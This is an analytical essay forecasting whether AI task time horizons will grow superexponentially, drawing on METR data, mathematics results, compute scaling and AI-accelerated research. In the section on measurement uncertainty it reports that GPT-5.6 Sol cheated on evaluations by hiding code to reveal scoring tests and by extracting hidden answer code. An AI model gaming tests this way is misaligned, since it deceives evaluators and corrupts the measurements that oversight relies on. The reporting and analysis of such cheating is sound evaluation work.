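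| Test | Human time per problem | Brown's yearly steps | Commenter's dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school problems | 5 seconds | 2022 | not given |
| MATH, harder school problems | 1 minute | 2023 | September 2024 |
| AIME, a US competition | 10 minutes | 2024 | December 2024 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 100 minutes | 2025 | July 2025 |

The human times are rough estimates. Alex Wei, another OpenAI researcher, gave Scientific American similar figures for the competitions but said grade-school problems take a second or two.

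A tenfold increase each year is a straight trend with a doubling time of 3.6 months. It would reach about 17 hours in 2026, a working month in 2027 and ten working months in 2028. Progress until the spring of 2026 roughly fitted this trend. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Sebastian Bubeck estimates that in two years models went from simulating minutes of a student's thinking to simulating days or even a week. An increase from ten minutes to two working days in two years is also a doubling every 3.6 months.

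Brown used the trend to predict that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems around 2028. These are seven mathematics problems chosen in 2000, each with a $1 million reward. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, according to Mint's *OpenAI says it has solved a millennium prize problem*. Two weeks before the result, Brown had bet against a researcher at another leading company who thought it would take until after 2027, according to 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员*. Brown had also expected it to take longer than it did.

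More results followed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens of open problems solved within a few months, by AI alone or by people with heavy AI assistance. It also reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. If the proof holds, AI has helped settle arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

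Hilton was surprised too. He had expected this level to take at least a couple more years, and he asked whether time horizons in mathematics had grown superexponentially. His case for a straight trend assumes that the length of task AI can learn from, which should grow in proportion to its training, rises together with the time people would need for those tasks. If training grew exponentially while the human time grew even faster, that assumption would be wrong, and he would have to reconsider how soon AI will surpass people in other fields.

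### Famous solutions are a biased sample

Calculating a time horizon requires a success rate, and announcements of solved problems leave out the failures. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems, produced by an internal version of Astra. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes Brown's admission that the company had tried other major problems without success.

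On Hilton's hardest-subtask curve, an 83% success rate on 100-minute Olympiad problems implies a 50% horizon of about eight hours in July 2025. The table assumes that the open problems of September 2026, 14 months later, would each take a mathematician 2,000 hours, or one working year.

| Share of attempted problems solved | Implied 50% horizon | Doubling time since July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 hours | 1.8 months |
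| 20% | 500 hours | 2.4 months |
| 5% | about 105 hours | 3.8 months |
| 1% | about 20 hours | 11 months |

If the models solved one in twenty of the problems they tried, the trend didn't bend, but if they solved half, mathematics sped up greatly. The commenter who redated the tests put the success rate on Millennium problems at about 20%, but one solution out of a handful of problems is too little evidence to establish that rate. The result also depends on how long each problem is assumed to take. If each would take ten working years, the horizons in the table are ten times as long, and a 5% success rate implies a doubling every two months.

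It is also hard to estimate how long a mathematician needs for a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve. Another commenter suggested that nobody is competent at problems of Millennium difficulty, so the time humans appear to need for them is artificially long. Hilton replied that some mathematicians routinely spend thousands of hours on one problem, and that even a lower bound of that size would be informative. He also proposed adding up the time everyone has spent on the problem. That total would be much larger, so comparing it with 100 minutes for a single Olympiad contestant would make the trend appear to bend simply because the measure had changed.

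Some of the sudden rush of solutions may come from people starting to ask models for them. Two earlier models, Sol and Fable, have both proved one of Astra's ten results, the existence of non-sofic groups, through their ordinary chat interfaces. thezvi concludes that there was an overhang: models could already prove more than anyone had asked them to. If so, their ability grew more smoothly than the list of solutions.

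The commenter's dates in the earlier table support the same conclusion. According to those dates, models went from one-minute to 100-minute problems in ten months, doubling every month and a half. Another 14 months at that rate would give about 1,000 hours. The results of September 2026 would then have continued a steep trend that began with the reasoning models of 2024, and Brown would have been surprised because his yearly steps were too slow.

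### How much of the jump was compute?

The Navier–Stokes run used 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens over 88 hours. Patel calculates that a person thinking full time would need about 4,000 years to produce that much thought. The ten solutions of August were far cheaper, costing about $2,000 in total at the public prices for GPT-5.6 Sol. Brown said at the time that OpenAI could use much more computation.

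According to Hilton, doubling the number of random attempts at the hardest part of a task doubles a model's horizon, so a thousandfold increase in computation could add ten doublings without any improvement in the model. Real agents would gain less. Brown says that agents working in parallel are less efficient than one agent with the whole context, and 许 reports that they also duplicate work and lose time to communication. A fair trend would still compare models at similar spending, or at least show how much each result cost.

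Brown gives the multi-agent arrangement at most 10% of the credit for the Millennium result and attributes most of it to a very strong general model. This weakens the case that dividing work among thousands of agents unlocked a new ability. But his estimate covers only the arrangement, not the total number of tokens, which could have mattered much more.

Epoch's index of mathematical benchmark results shows no clear bend. A commenter who checked it for Hilton found steady growth, with a possible jump at GPT-6 Astra that was barely distinguishable from noise. The index relies mostly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. Errors in that set had hidden earlier progress, and GPT-5's published score of 32% should have been about 55%. Part of the apparent leap in 2026 may therefore be ability that models gained in 2025.

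Hilton doesn't think the straight index settles his question. An index could rise steadily with the length of task AI can learn from while the time people need for those tasks rises faster, because people and AI find different things hard. This is possible, but nobody has yet measured mathematical horizons with a known set of attempts, a fixed success rate and comparable spending. Without such measurements, the surge is weak evidence of superexponential growth.

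Even if the trend in mathematics did bend, the change might not spread to METR's tasks, because a checker can verify a formal proof and an agent can retry a failed one without harm. Bubeck argues that mathematics also teaches models a more general skill, finding and fixing their own errors, because one mistake can destroy a long proof. If that skill carries over well, horizons for other work should soon rise faster too, but Epoch's general index had not sped up noticeably by autumn 2026.

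### When AI speeds up AI research

The trend could also bend without a new ability in the usual sense, because AI systems help build their successors. If existing abilities automate more of the research, every kind of improvement can arrive sooner, including gradual ones.

Forecasters have modelled this feedback for years. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes two earlier models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE, that divide AI research and development into many tasks. Both include an estimate of how much more effective compute is needed to go from automating 20% of those tasks to all of them. In these models, the share of tasks automated and the compute available for experiments and for running the AI workers determine how fast software improves, and better software helps automate more tasks.

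In 2025 Hilton thought this effect was far too small to explain the steepening since 2024. He believed that more computing infrastructure and new research ideas were driving the trend, and that AI contributed little to either. Even in programming, METR's study of how much AI helped developers had found minimal gains at best. The timing supports his view, because the trend steepened before agents could do much research work.

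By late 2026, the strongest evidence of a recent acceleration at one company was METR's review of Anthropic's internal records, which found AI there improving about twice as fast since October 2025. If half of progress comes from growing compute and half from research, and AI multiplies the speed of research by *s*, total progress speeds up by a factor of (1 + *s*)/2. For AI assistance to explain the whole doubling, it would have to make research three times as fast. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for the overall speedup corresponds to research going 1.6 to 5 times as fast.

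Brown considers a threefold research speedup enormous, though he doesn't rule out anything from 50% to tenfold. With the same half-and-half split, a four-month doubling time would fall to 3.2 months if research went 50% faster, two months if it went three times as fast, and about three weeks if it went ten times as fast.

He expects experiments to be the main limit. In mathematics, progress depends almost entirely on thinking, which AI can do quickly and in parallel. Machine-learning researchers have to train models and wait for the results, and often can't design the next experiment until the last one has finished. If thinking and programming make up a share *a* of research time, and AI makes that share *k* times faster, research as a whole speeds up by

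$$s=\frac{1}{(1-a)+a/k}$$

If thinking and programming take up half of research time (*a* = 1/2), making them instant only doubles the speed of research. A threefold gain requires them to take up at least two-thirds of the time, and a tenfold gain requires at least 90%. AI could also raise the limit by choosing better experiments or making each one smaller, which the formula doesn't include.

Anthropic's acceleration could have other causes, including more computing power, a new training method or catching up with rivals. Hilton took the lack of acceleration in Epoch's mathematics index as a sign that feedback from AI research was not a major cause of the surge in mathematics. But faster research inside a company takes time to reach released models, and Anthropic's unreleased models were ahead of its public ones. If the public trend bends in 2027, just as agents gain better memory or planning,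 faster research could cause much of the bend.

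## What evidence would show that a new ability will bend the trend?

A convincing forecast that a new ability will bend the trend needs evidence about the ability itself, gathered before the trend steepens. If the public trend steepens in 2027, forecasters may not be able to detect the change for a year or more, and they won't be able to tell from the time horizons alone whether a new ability, faster research or more computing power caused it.

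### Four curves fit the same data

METR first fits a success curve to each AI model and then draws a trend through the resulting horizons. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of the Time Horizon 1.1 results, does both at once with item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised exams. Each AI model has an ability *θ*. Each task has a difficulty *b* and a number *a* for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones:

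$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human, plus a random amount for each task, so two one-hour tasks can differ in difficulty. The reanalysis fits four curves for *θ* over time: a straight line, a quadratic that accelerates, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-curve that levels off. All four fit the results about equally well but produce very different forecasts.

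| Growth of ability | One-month horizon, mean date (95% range) | 125-year horizon, mean date (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

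The straight and quadratic trends reach a one-month horizon ten months apart and a 125-year horizon, which the reanalysis links to the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder, 31 months apart. The true ranges are wider, because the method treats the human completion times as exact.

The reanalysis also tried a curve in which the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimated date stayed close to the starting assumption, so METR's results contain almost no information about whether the horizon will become infinite.

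Thomas Kwa of METR replied that data going back to 2019 should narrow the choice among the four shapes. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole record best. When the reanalysis added the older models, all four shapes still fitted about equally well, but none fitted the visible kink in 2024 well. A new technique might produce a sudden kink like that, but the reanalysis didn't include a line with a break in it.

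The two sides also disagreed about the 80% horizon. The reanalysis counts the full spread of difficulty among tasks of the same length, which gives one leading model an 80% horizon of about 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42. Kwa answered that METR's curve already reflects much of this spread, because METR fits it to easy and hard tasks together. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model, and his 80% horizons were about twice METR's. He suspected the difference arose because he had calculated horizons only for tasks that people had completed, not those whose times METR had estimated.

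This disagreement is mostly about the level of the trend line, but the level also affects when a given horizon is reached. In the reanalysis, counting the full spread of difficulty delays a one-month 80% horizon by 20 months on the straight trend and 11 months on the quadratic trend, which rises faster.

### The newest measurements are the least certain

A bend would appear first in the newest models, whose horizons are the hardest to measure. In its March 2026 analysis, METR counted about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks, and no task was longer than 30 hours. METR considered the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. It also tested how much other reasonable choices would change the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6.

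| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Both changes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

A few long machine-learning tasks account for almost all of the effect of leaving out the public tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. Still, a handful of tasks accounts for nearly five hours of Opus 4.6's twelve-hour time horizon.

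The adjustment for errors is more worrying for anyone looking for a bend. When human times contain random errors, the longest recorded times are more likely to be too long than too short, so the strongest models appear to have longer horizons than they do. METR found little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so a straight trend could appear to bend upwards just as the models reached the longest tasks. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was an hour, the horizon doubled every five months in the year between them, not every 3.3 months. METR warns that the size of the adjustment is very uncertain.

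Cheating can make a measurement almost useless. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
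|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The first and last values are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or 18 months of progress at the recent pace. METR doesn't consider any of them robust. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research, based partly on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend. That was a sensible way to assess the model's risks, but because the judgement relied partly on the trend, it isn't evidence that the trend stayed straight.

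Even a release that raises fewer problems is a weak test of whether the trend is bending. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes and called the model "on-trend". But the confidence interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes, so the result is also compatible with a model four months ahead of the trend or four months behind it.

A superexponential trend that looks straight after one year may be obvious after two, but it would also be harder to measure by then. Even a straight trend that starts at 12 hours and doubles every four months would reach 768 hours in two years, or between four and five working months. METR would need many tasks of that length, with reliable human completion times.

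### A curve on one scale can be straight on another

The slope of the time-horizon line is the product of two rates. If an index measures ability in points,

$$\frac{\text{doublings}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{doublings}}{\text{point}}\times\frac{\text{points}}{\text{month}}$$

The line can therefore bend while models keep improving on the index at the same rate, as Lifland expects. If models gain 15 index points a year, the 80% horizon doubles every four months when each doubling takes five points, but every 3.2 months when it takes four. Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, which shows that the number of points per doubling can also vary because of the tasks.

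An index of ability has the same problem. Its designers must assume how gains in benchmark scores convert into index points, and a different assumption would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others. New benchmarks also tend to test what developers are training models to do at the time. Many published since 2024, for example, cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If these benchmarks separate recent models more sharply than older benchmarks separated earlier models, steady improvement will look like acceleration.

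Of the 228 tasks in METR's suite, 66 are single short actions, and nearly all the rest are longer pieces of work. A model that masters the short actions is therefore also moving on to what is effectively a different test. Both lines steepened in 2024, but they may agree partly because both moved to harder reasoning tasks at about the same time.

All of this matters a great deal to anyone who credits a bend in the trend to a new ability, because they have to show that agents gained the ability and that this let them do longer tasks. Someone who only wants to know when AI could do a month-long project can mostly ignore it, because the horizon is already measured in units of human work.

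### What a forecaster would have to show

The case for an unlock is a chain of claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Agents lack the ability now | Poor results on a direct test, with current models and good scaffolds |
| Its absence causes most failures on long tasks | Records of failed runs, traced to their causes |
| Supplying it lengthens the tasks agents can do | The same model on the same short and long tasks, with and without the ability |
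| The gain transfers | Similar gains in other fields, including work without automatic tests |
| Developers can build it | A method that already works on a small scale and improves with more compute, at an acceptable cost |
| It adds to the existing trend | A larger gain than ordinary improvements would bring in the same period |
| The forecast is a real prediction | A date, a number and a test, published in advance |

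The most informative evidence would come from an experiment that compares performance with and without the ability. Errors in the human completion times and unusual tasks affect both sides of the comparison, so it can detect an effect that would be hard to see in a single model's time horizon. For example, the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon is 3.6 doublings wide, so a gain of one doubling would be hard to see.

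A bigger gain on long tasks than on short ones is not enough to show that a new ability will bend the trend, because any reduction in mistakes produces that pattern. The table shows what happens when an ordinary improvement halves a constant hazard rate.

| Task length | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Half the old horizon | 71% | 84% |
| Equal to the old horizon | 50% | 71% |
| Twice the old horizon | 25% | 50% |
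| Four times the old horizon | 6% | 25% |

A fair test would compare the new ability with another improvement, such as a somewhat larger model, that helps equally on short tasks. Suppose both raise success on the shortest tasks in the table from 71% to 84%. If the larger model reaches 50% on tasks twice as long as the old horizon and the model with the new ability reaches 65%, the ability helps specifically with long tasks.

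Switching off a new ability can also help to separate its effect from that of faster research. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's report on Anthropic, which found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration of late 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but the data behind this estimate aren't public. Even if the estimate is right, faster research would bring many improvements at once, and observers might credit whichever was easiest to notice. If the newest models also had better memory, researchers could switch it off and see how much shorter the models' time horizon became. They would also need to test a model trained without it, since a model that has learned to rely on memory may do unusually badly when memory is removed.

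Forecasts more often give a date than name an ability. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi gives a somewhat less than 50% chance that a superintelligence able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. He would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless people had acted to slow progress. Events could count against this forecast, but if it came true, that wouldn't show which ability had mattered.

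A forecast about memory might be that by the end of 2027, on projects in an unfamiliar codebase, an agent that learns on the job will have a time horizon at least four times as long as the same agent without learning. On ten-minute tasks, the two would perform almost equally. If the difference turned out to be small at every task length, the forecast would be wrong, whatever happened to METR's trend line.

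### How large the effect has to be

Under a constant hazard rate, halving fatal failures per hour of task length doubles the time horizon, which takes four months at the recent pace. Removing 90% of them produces 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months of progress. At the old horizon, halving the hazard raises success from 50% to 71%, not to the 75% that would result if half of the failed runs succeeded, because some runs that survive one mistake fail later for another reason.

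A missing ability rarely explains every failure, and a new version of it rarely works every time. If its absence causes a share *a* of the hazard, and the new ability prevents a share *r* of those failures, then

$$\text{doublings gained} = -\log_2(1-ar)$$

| Share of hazard caused by the missing ability | Share of those failures prevented | Gain in horizon | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
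| 25% | 90% | 1.3× | 1.5 months |
| 50% | 90% | 1.8× | 3.4 months |
| 90% | 90% | 5.3× | 9.6 months |
| 100% | 90% | 10× | 13 months |

An ability whose absence causes half of the hazard can add at most one doubling, even if it works perfectly. An impressive demonstration shows that *r* is high, but the effect on the trend will still be small if *a* is low. Failure records are therefore important because they help to estimate *a*.

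The formula assumes a constant hazard, and it doesn't apply if agents fail because one subtask is too hard for them.

A new ability bends the trend only if developers also keep making most of their other improvements. To double the horizon every four months, they must already remove half of the remaining hazard every four months, or 87.5% in a year. Suppose a new ability spreads through model releases over one year and removes 90% of the hazard. If all other progress stopped, the horizon would double 3.3 times that year, barely distinguishable from the usual three. If other progress continued at half its usual pace, the horizon would double 4.8 times, or once every two and a half months.

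A single large gain is evidence only of a one-time jump in the trend's level. Showing that the slope has changed lastingly would require evidence that the ability keeps improving quickly after it is introduced, or that it speeds up other improvements.

### Recovery, memory and planning against the list

The case that a new ability will bend the trend is most complete for error recovery. Agents visibly lack it, training on their own failures improves it, and the results suggest several workable methods. The weakest part of this case is the share of failures that better recovery could prevent. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs. If better recovery could prevent 90% of the other failures and none of these, it would remove about half of the hazard and gain four months. The gain could be larger, because better recovery might also help with some gradual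 failures, but four months is much less than one would expect from assuming that every failure begins with a repairable mistake.

The theoretical case that memory will bend the trend is stronger than the experimental one, because researchers have mostly tested whether models can find facts in long texts or keep track of short artificial tasks. Researchers still need to compare the same strong agent with and without lasting learning over days or weeks of realistic work. They also need failure records that show how often agents fail because they forgot something or never learned it.

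Leading models now do well on direct tests of planning, which use formal problems, but most of them lose money on the longer task of running a simulated company. Making agents follow their chosen plans helped a lot with household tasks but little with software. These results suggest that planning itself is no longer the main missing ability, although agents may still be poor at judging when evidence is strong enough to abandon a plan.

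Two attempts at open-ended research show that problem in detail. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes experiments that gave leading agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing to work on the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The researchers who wrote those papers judged the results and rejected both. The team that ran the experiments then spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs.

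The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Their automated reviews found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of doing better work. Both agents stopped after spending less than half their budget for model use.

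These agents had noticed many of their errors, so better error detection alone would probably not have saved the papers. Better memory might have helped them follow instructions that they ignored, such as how long to explore. But the research team mainly blamed poor judgement, which isn't clearly a problem of recovery, memory or planning. Two runs are too few to show what share of long-task failures has this cause, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Repeating the exercise with dozens of questions would give much better evidence than another set of short software tasks.

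### Does the trend hold in real research work?

A gain that appears only on benchmarks fails the transfer test. In September 2026, OpenAI published data on how often its agents succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out uncertain cases. OpenAI reported that success generally increased from January to July, but more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

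In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam drew a less favourable conclusion from the same data. The agents succeeded without help on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and their 80% horizon was roughly 15 minutes. Results for July were similar to those for the whole seven months. Epoch's index implied an 80% horizon of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long. Naam acknowledged that OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's, but thought this could not explain such a large gap.

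OpenAI's November figures looked better on longer tasks. Between March and October, unaided success at least doubled both on tasks of two to four hours and on tasks of four to eight hours. But Naam found that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

Both can be true. The table's figures come from fitting a METR-style success curve to the two rates OpenAI published for each month, with each group of tasks placed at the geometric midpoint of its range.

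| Implied horizon | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6× |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3× |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the recent trend on METR's tasks. At its rate of growth, the 80% horizon would take more than a year and a half to double. This calculation is rough because it draws each curve through only two points and the 80% values lie outside the range of those points. But the result for October is close to Naam's adjusted figure of 16 minutes. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at long tasks while remaining nearly as unreliable as before on short ones.

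An ability that specifically helps with long work would flatten the success curve in this way, but so would a change in the tasks that researchers hand over. In the September data, researchers delegated more high-level and longer work, which might make the average task harder. Other changes could make it easier, because success rates in the November data ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs finished models. If a fifth of all tasks shifted from that kind of coding to monitoring, the average success rate would rise by 11 percentage points without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI could tell these two causes apart by giving each new model the same set of past research tasks, then repeating the test with its memory or its recovery tools switched off.

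## Why do many forecasters doubt that a bend is near?

Agents can lack important abilities and still improve along a straight line. The main theoretical reason to expect this is that feedback gets rarer as tasks get longer. If an agent learns only from the final result, a task twice as long gives it feedback half as often, so training for it should take about twice the compute. Compute has grown exponentially for years, so the time horizon should too. Other doubters expect costs to slow the growth of compute soon, which would flatten the line.

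### Where the argument comes from

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The estimate depends partly on what she called the effective horizon length, which is the amount of data a model must process, on average, before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A second's worth of data may be enough for predicting the next word, while running a company could require years' worth. Noisy scores and rare but important situations also lengthen the horizon.

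Her formula for training compute is

$$\text{training compute} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here *F* is the calculation the model does per second of experience, *H* is the effective horizon length in seconds, and *KP^α* is the number of such horizons that a model with *P* parameters needs. Doubling *H* therefore doubles the compute.

Cotra called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. Her median estimate of the total ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations, depending on *H*. If training compute grows fourfold a year, covering that ten-million-fold difference would take nearly 12 years.

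She also explained why *H* can be much shorter than the task. A customer-service call lasts several minutes, but a model mostly has to learn to write sensible English for it, which it can practise one word at a time. The right reply to a customer also rarely depends on how the call will end. But she thought some abilities might need horizons of years, because natural selection may have shaped them in people over generations that each lasted years.

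### A test with handwritten digits

Hilton, Tang and Schulman tested part of this idea in a very simple setting in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023). They showed a small network one handwritten digit after another and rewarded it for each correct label. To make learning artificially harder, they set the training algorithm to treat each reward as if any of the last *h* or so answers might have earned it, and varied *h* from 1 to 256.

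In theory, the number of examples the network needs should be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon:

$$E(h) \approx a + b\,h$$

The fixed part comes from the difficulty of recognising digits, and the growing part comes from not knowing which answer earned the reward. The formula closely matched the number of examples needed to reach 99% accuracy, but the fit was worse for short horizons and larger networks.

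Doubling the horizon therefore takes less than twice as many examples at first. If *a* is 100 times *b*, going from *h* = 10 to 20 takes 9% more examples, from 100 to 200 takes 50% more, and from 1,000 to 2,000 takes 91% more. With steady exponential growth in compute, the horizon would rise quickly at first and then settle onto a straight line, the opposite of a superexponential trend, which gets steeper over time.

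The experiment leaves out most of what makes long tasks hard. Each digit was independent of the one before, so the network's actions didn't affect what came next, and it never had to explore. Hilton and colleagues doubted whether the fixed part is negligible in any realistic task. They found that a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2 as on the digits, and thought a longer horizon was a plausible reason.

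More recent work relies on the result without testing it on long tasks. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites it to support matching the number of steps an agent may take in training to its competence. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, could predict the results of training runs with up to 100 times more compute, but only in two video games. Their findings support the assumption that reinforcement learning improves smoothly with compute, but don't show how the compute needed rises with the length of real work.

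### From feedback to human working time

The theory concerns how much output an AI has to produce for each unit of feedback, while METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people. To connect them, Hilton assumes that the two grow together. He calls this step speculative, and the recent surge in mathematics has made him less sure of it.

Suppose the compute needed to train for a task rises as a power *β* of its length *L*:

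$$\text{compute} \propto L^{\beta}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{horizon's doubling time}=\beta\times\text{compute's doubling time}$$

The sparse-feedback argument sets *β* at 1, but a new ability could lower it. For example, an agent that could reliably judge its own partial progress would get useful feedback long before the end of a task. If *β* fell to one half, the horizon would double twice as often, but the trend would still be straight. It would curve upwards only if *β* kept falling as tasks got longer. An ability that halved the cost of training at every task length would add just one doubling.

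The argument is therefore a good reason to treat a straight line as the default, but it doesn't rule out a change in slope. Hilton thinks the trend will probably curve upwards eventually. In 2025 he objected only to giving more than about 5% weight to a superexponential curve fitted to METR's existing measurements. Lifland mostly agreed with him about the data but expects a curve because of the general arguments about agency skills, so new measurements over a year or two are unlikely to settle their disagreement.

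### Sourbut's account: practice on relevant tasks

The AI researcher Oly Sourbut reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. He treats a task's length as a rough count of its subtasks, which he imagines as random draws from a large pool. An agent's hazard rate is then the share of the pool that it can't yet do. He guesses that this share, *p*, falls as a power of the amount of relevant training data, *D*:

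$$p \propto D^{-k}\quad\Rightarrow\quad h \approx \frac{0.69}{p} \propto D^{k}$$

If data grows exponentially, so does the time horizon *h*. Sourbut compares this to Moore's law and Wright's law. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, while Wright's law links the falling cost of a technology to the total number of units produced. Wright's law can therefore predict a slowdown when production slows, and Sourbut's account likewise predicts that the time horizon will grow more slowly when data does.

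He expects that to happen soon. Companies have used up much of the text on the internet, so they increasingly have models practise on problems that a computer can check. He thinks companies have been increasing the compute for this practice perhaps tenfold a year. He expects growth to return to about fourfold a year, and then to fall to about 1.5-fold once AI companies are buying most of the available chips. The table shows what these rates would mean if the horizon grew in proportion to compute, starting from the 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra.

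| Growth in compute | Doubling time of the horizon | Time to a working month | Time to a working year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× a year | 3.6 months | 7 months | 20 months |
| 4× a year | 6 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| 1.5× a year | 20.5 months | 42 months | nearly 10 years |

The top row matches the recent pace, and the middle row is close to METR's long-run trend. The match is partly luck, because the calculation ignores better algorithms, which would shorten every doubling time. Still, it shows that the trend depends heavily on when compute growth slows. The AI Futures Project says that in the model behind *AI 2027*, diminishing returns begin only when compute scaling slows in 2029. If the slowdown comes two years earlier, the forecast loses two years of its fastest growth.

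Sourbut also expects practice in software and mathematics to help little with medical discovery, robotics or dealing with people, so he thinks each field will need its own data. A single hazard rate fits each agent's results fairly well, and he takes this as a sign that agents don't generalise unusually well. This is weak evidence, because several other explanations would produce almost the same curve. METR found large gaps between horizons in different fields, which is better evidence for his view.

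In a related prediction in 2025, Hilton expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics while it still did most office jobs worse than people, because mathematical answers are easy to check. He thought companies would eventually pay to collect slow feedback from the real world, but building the systems for it could take years, so a lag of two to five years or more between the two was plausible. The prediction looks right so far, since AI's results in mathematics are much more impressive than its results in running simulated businesses.

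In Sourbut's account, an unlock would have to let a model learn more from each example or gather relevant examples much faster. Continual learning might do both. He admits that the account doesn't easily explain why models do better when they reason for longer, although this was one of the main advances of 2024.

### Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

Toby Ord, whose half-life model described a constant hazard rate, thinks that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, the two newer uses of compute, are both running into limits. He argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the growth of next-word training had stalled by late 2024. Companies have since improved models in these two newer ways. He attributes most of the recent gains to longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

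Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the gains from more reasoning and more reinforcement learning, using benchmark results published by OpenAI. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more reasoning raised the o1 model's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more reasoning would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* explains that reinforcement learning yields less partly because it gives a model far less feedback per word than next-word training does.

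Companies could afford to scale up reinforcement learning quickly at first because they started from almost nothing. Ord estimated in October 2025 that they had increased the amount of reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), he estimated that companies could increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much compute as next-word training, and could then afford another tenfold increase. By his exchange rate, that hundredfold increase would help about as much as ten times more reasoning. He expected a small slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He also allowed that companies might find a new method to scale up, as they did in 2024.

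Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes both parts of the case. The comparison between reasoning and reinforcement learning comes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Better algorithms can also change the result greatly. In one study, done at a much smaller scale than o1, an improved method gained more than twice as much as an older one from the same increase in compute.

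Epoch AI also found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of roughly five to ten each year. To score about 27% on the FrontierMath test, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million and cost a third as much. The estimated yearly fall may be too optimistic for long tasks, because small, cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

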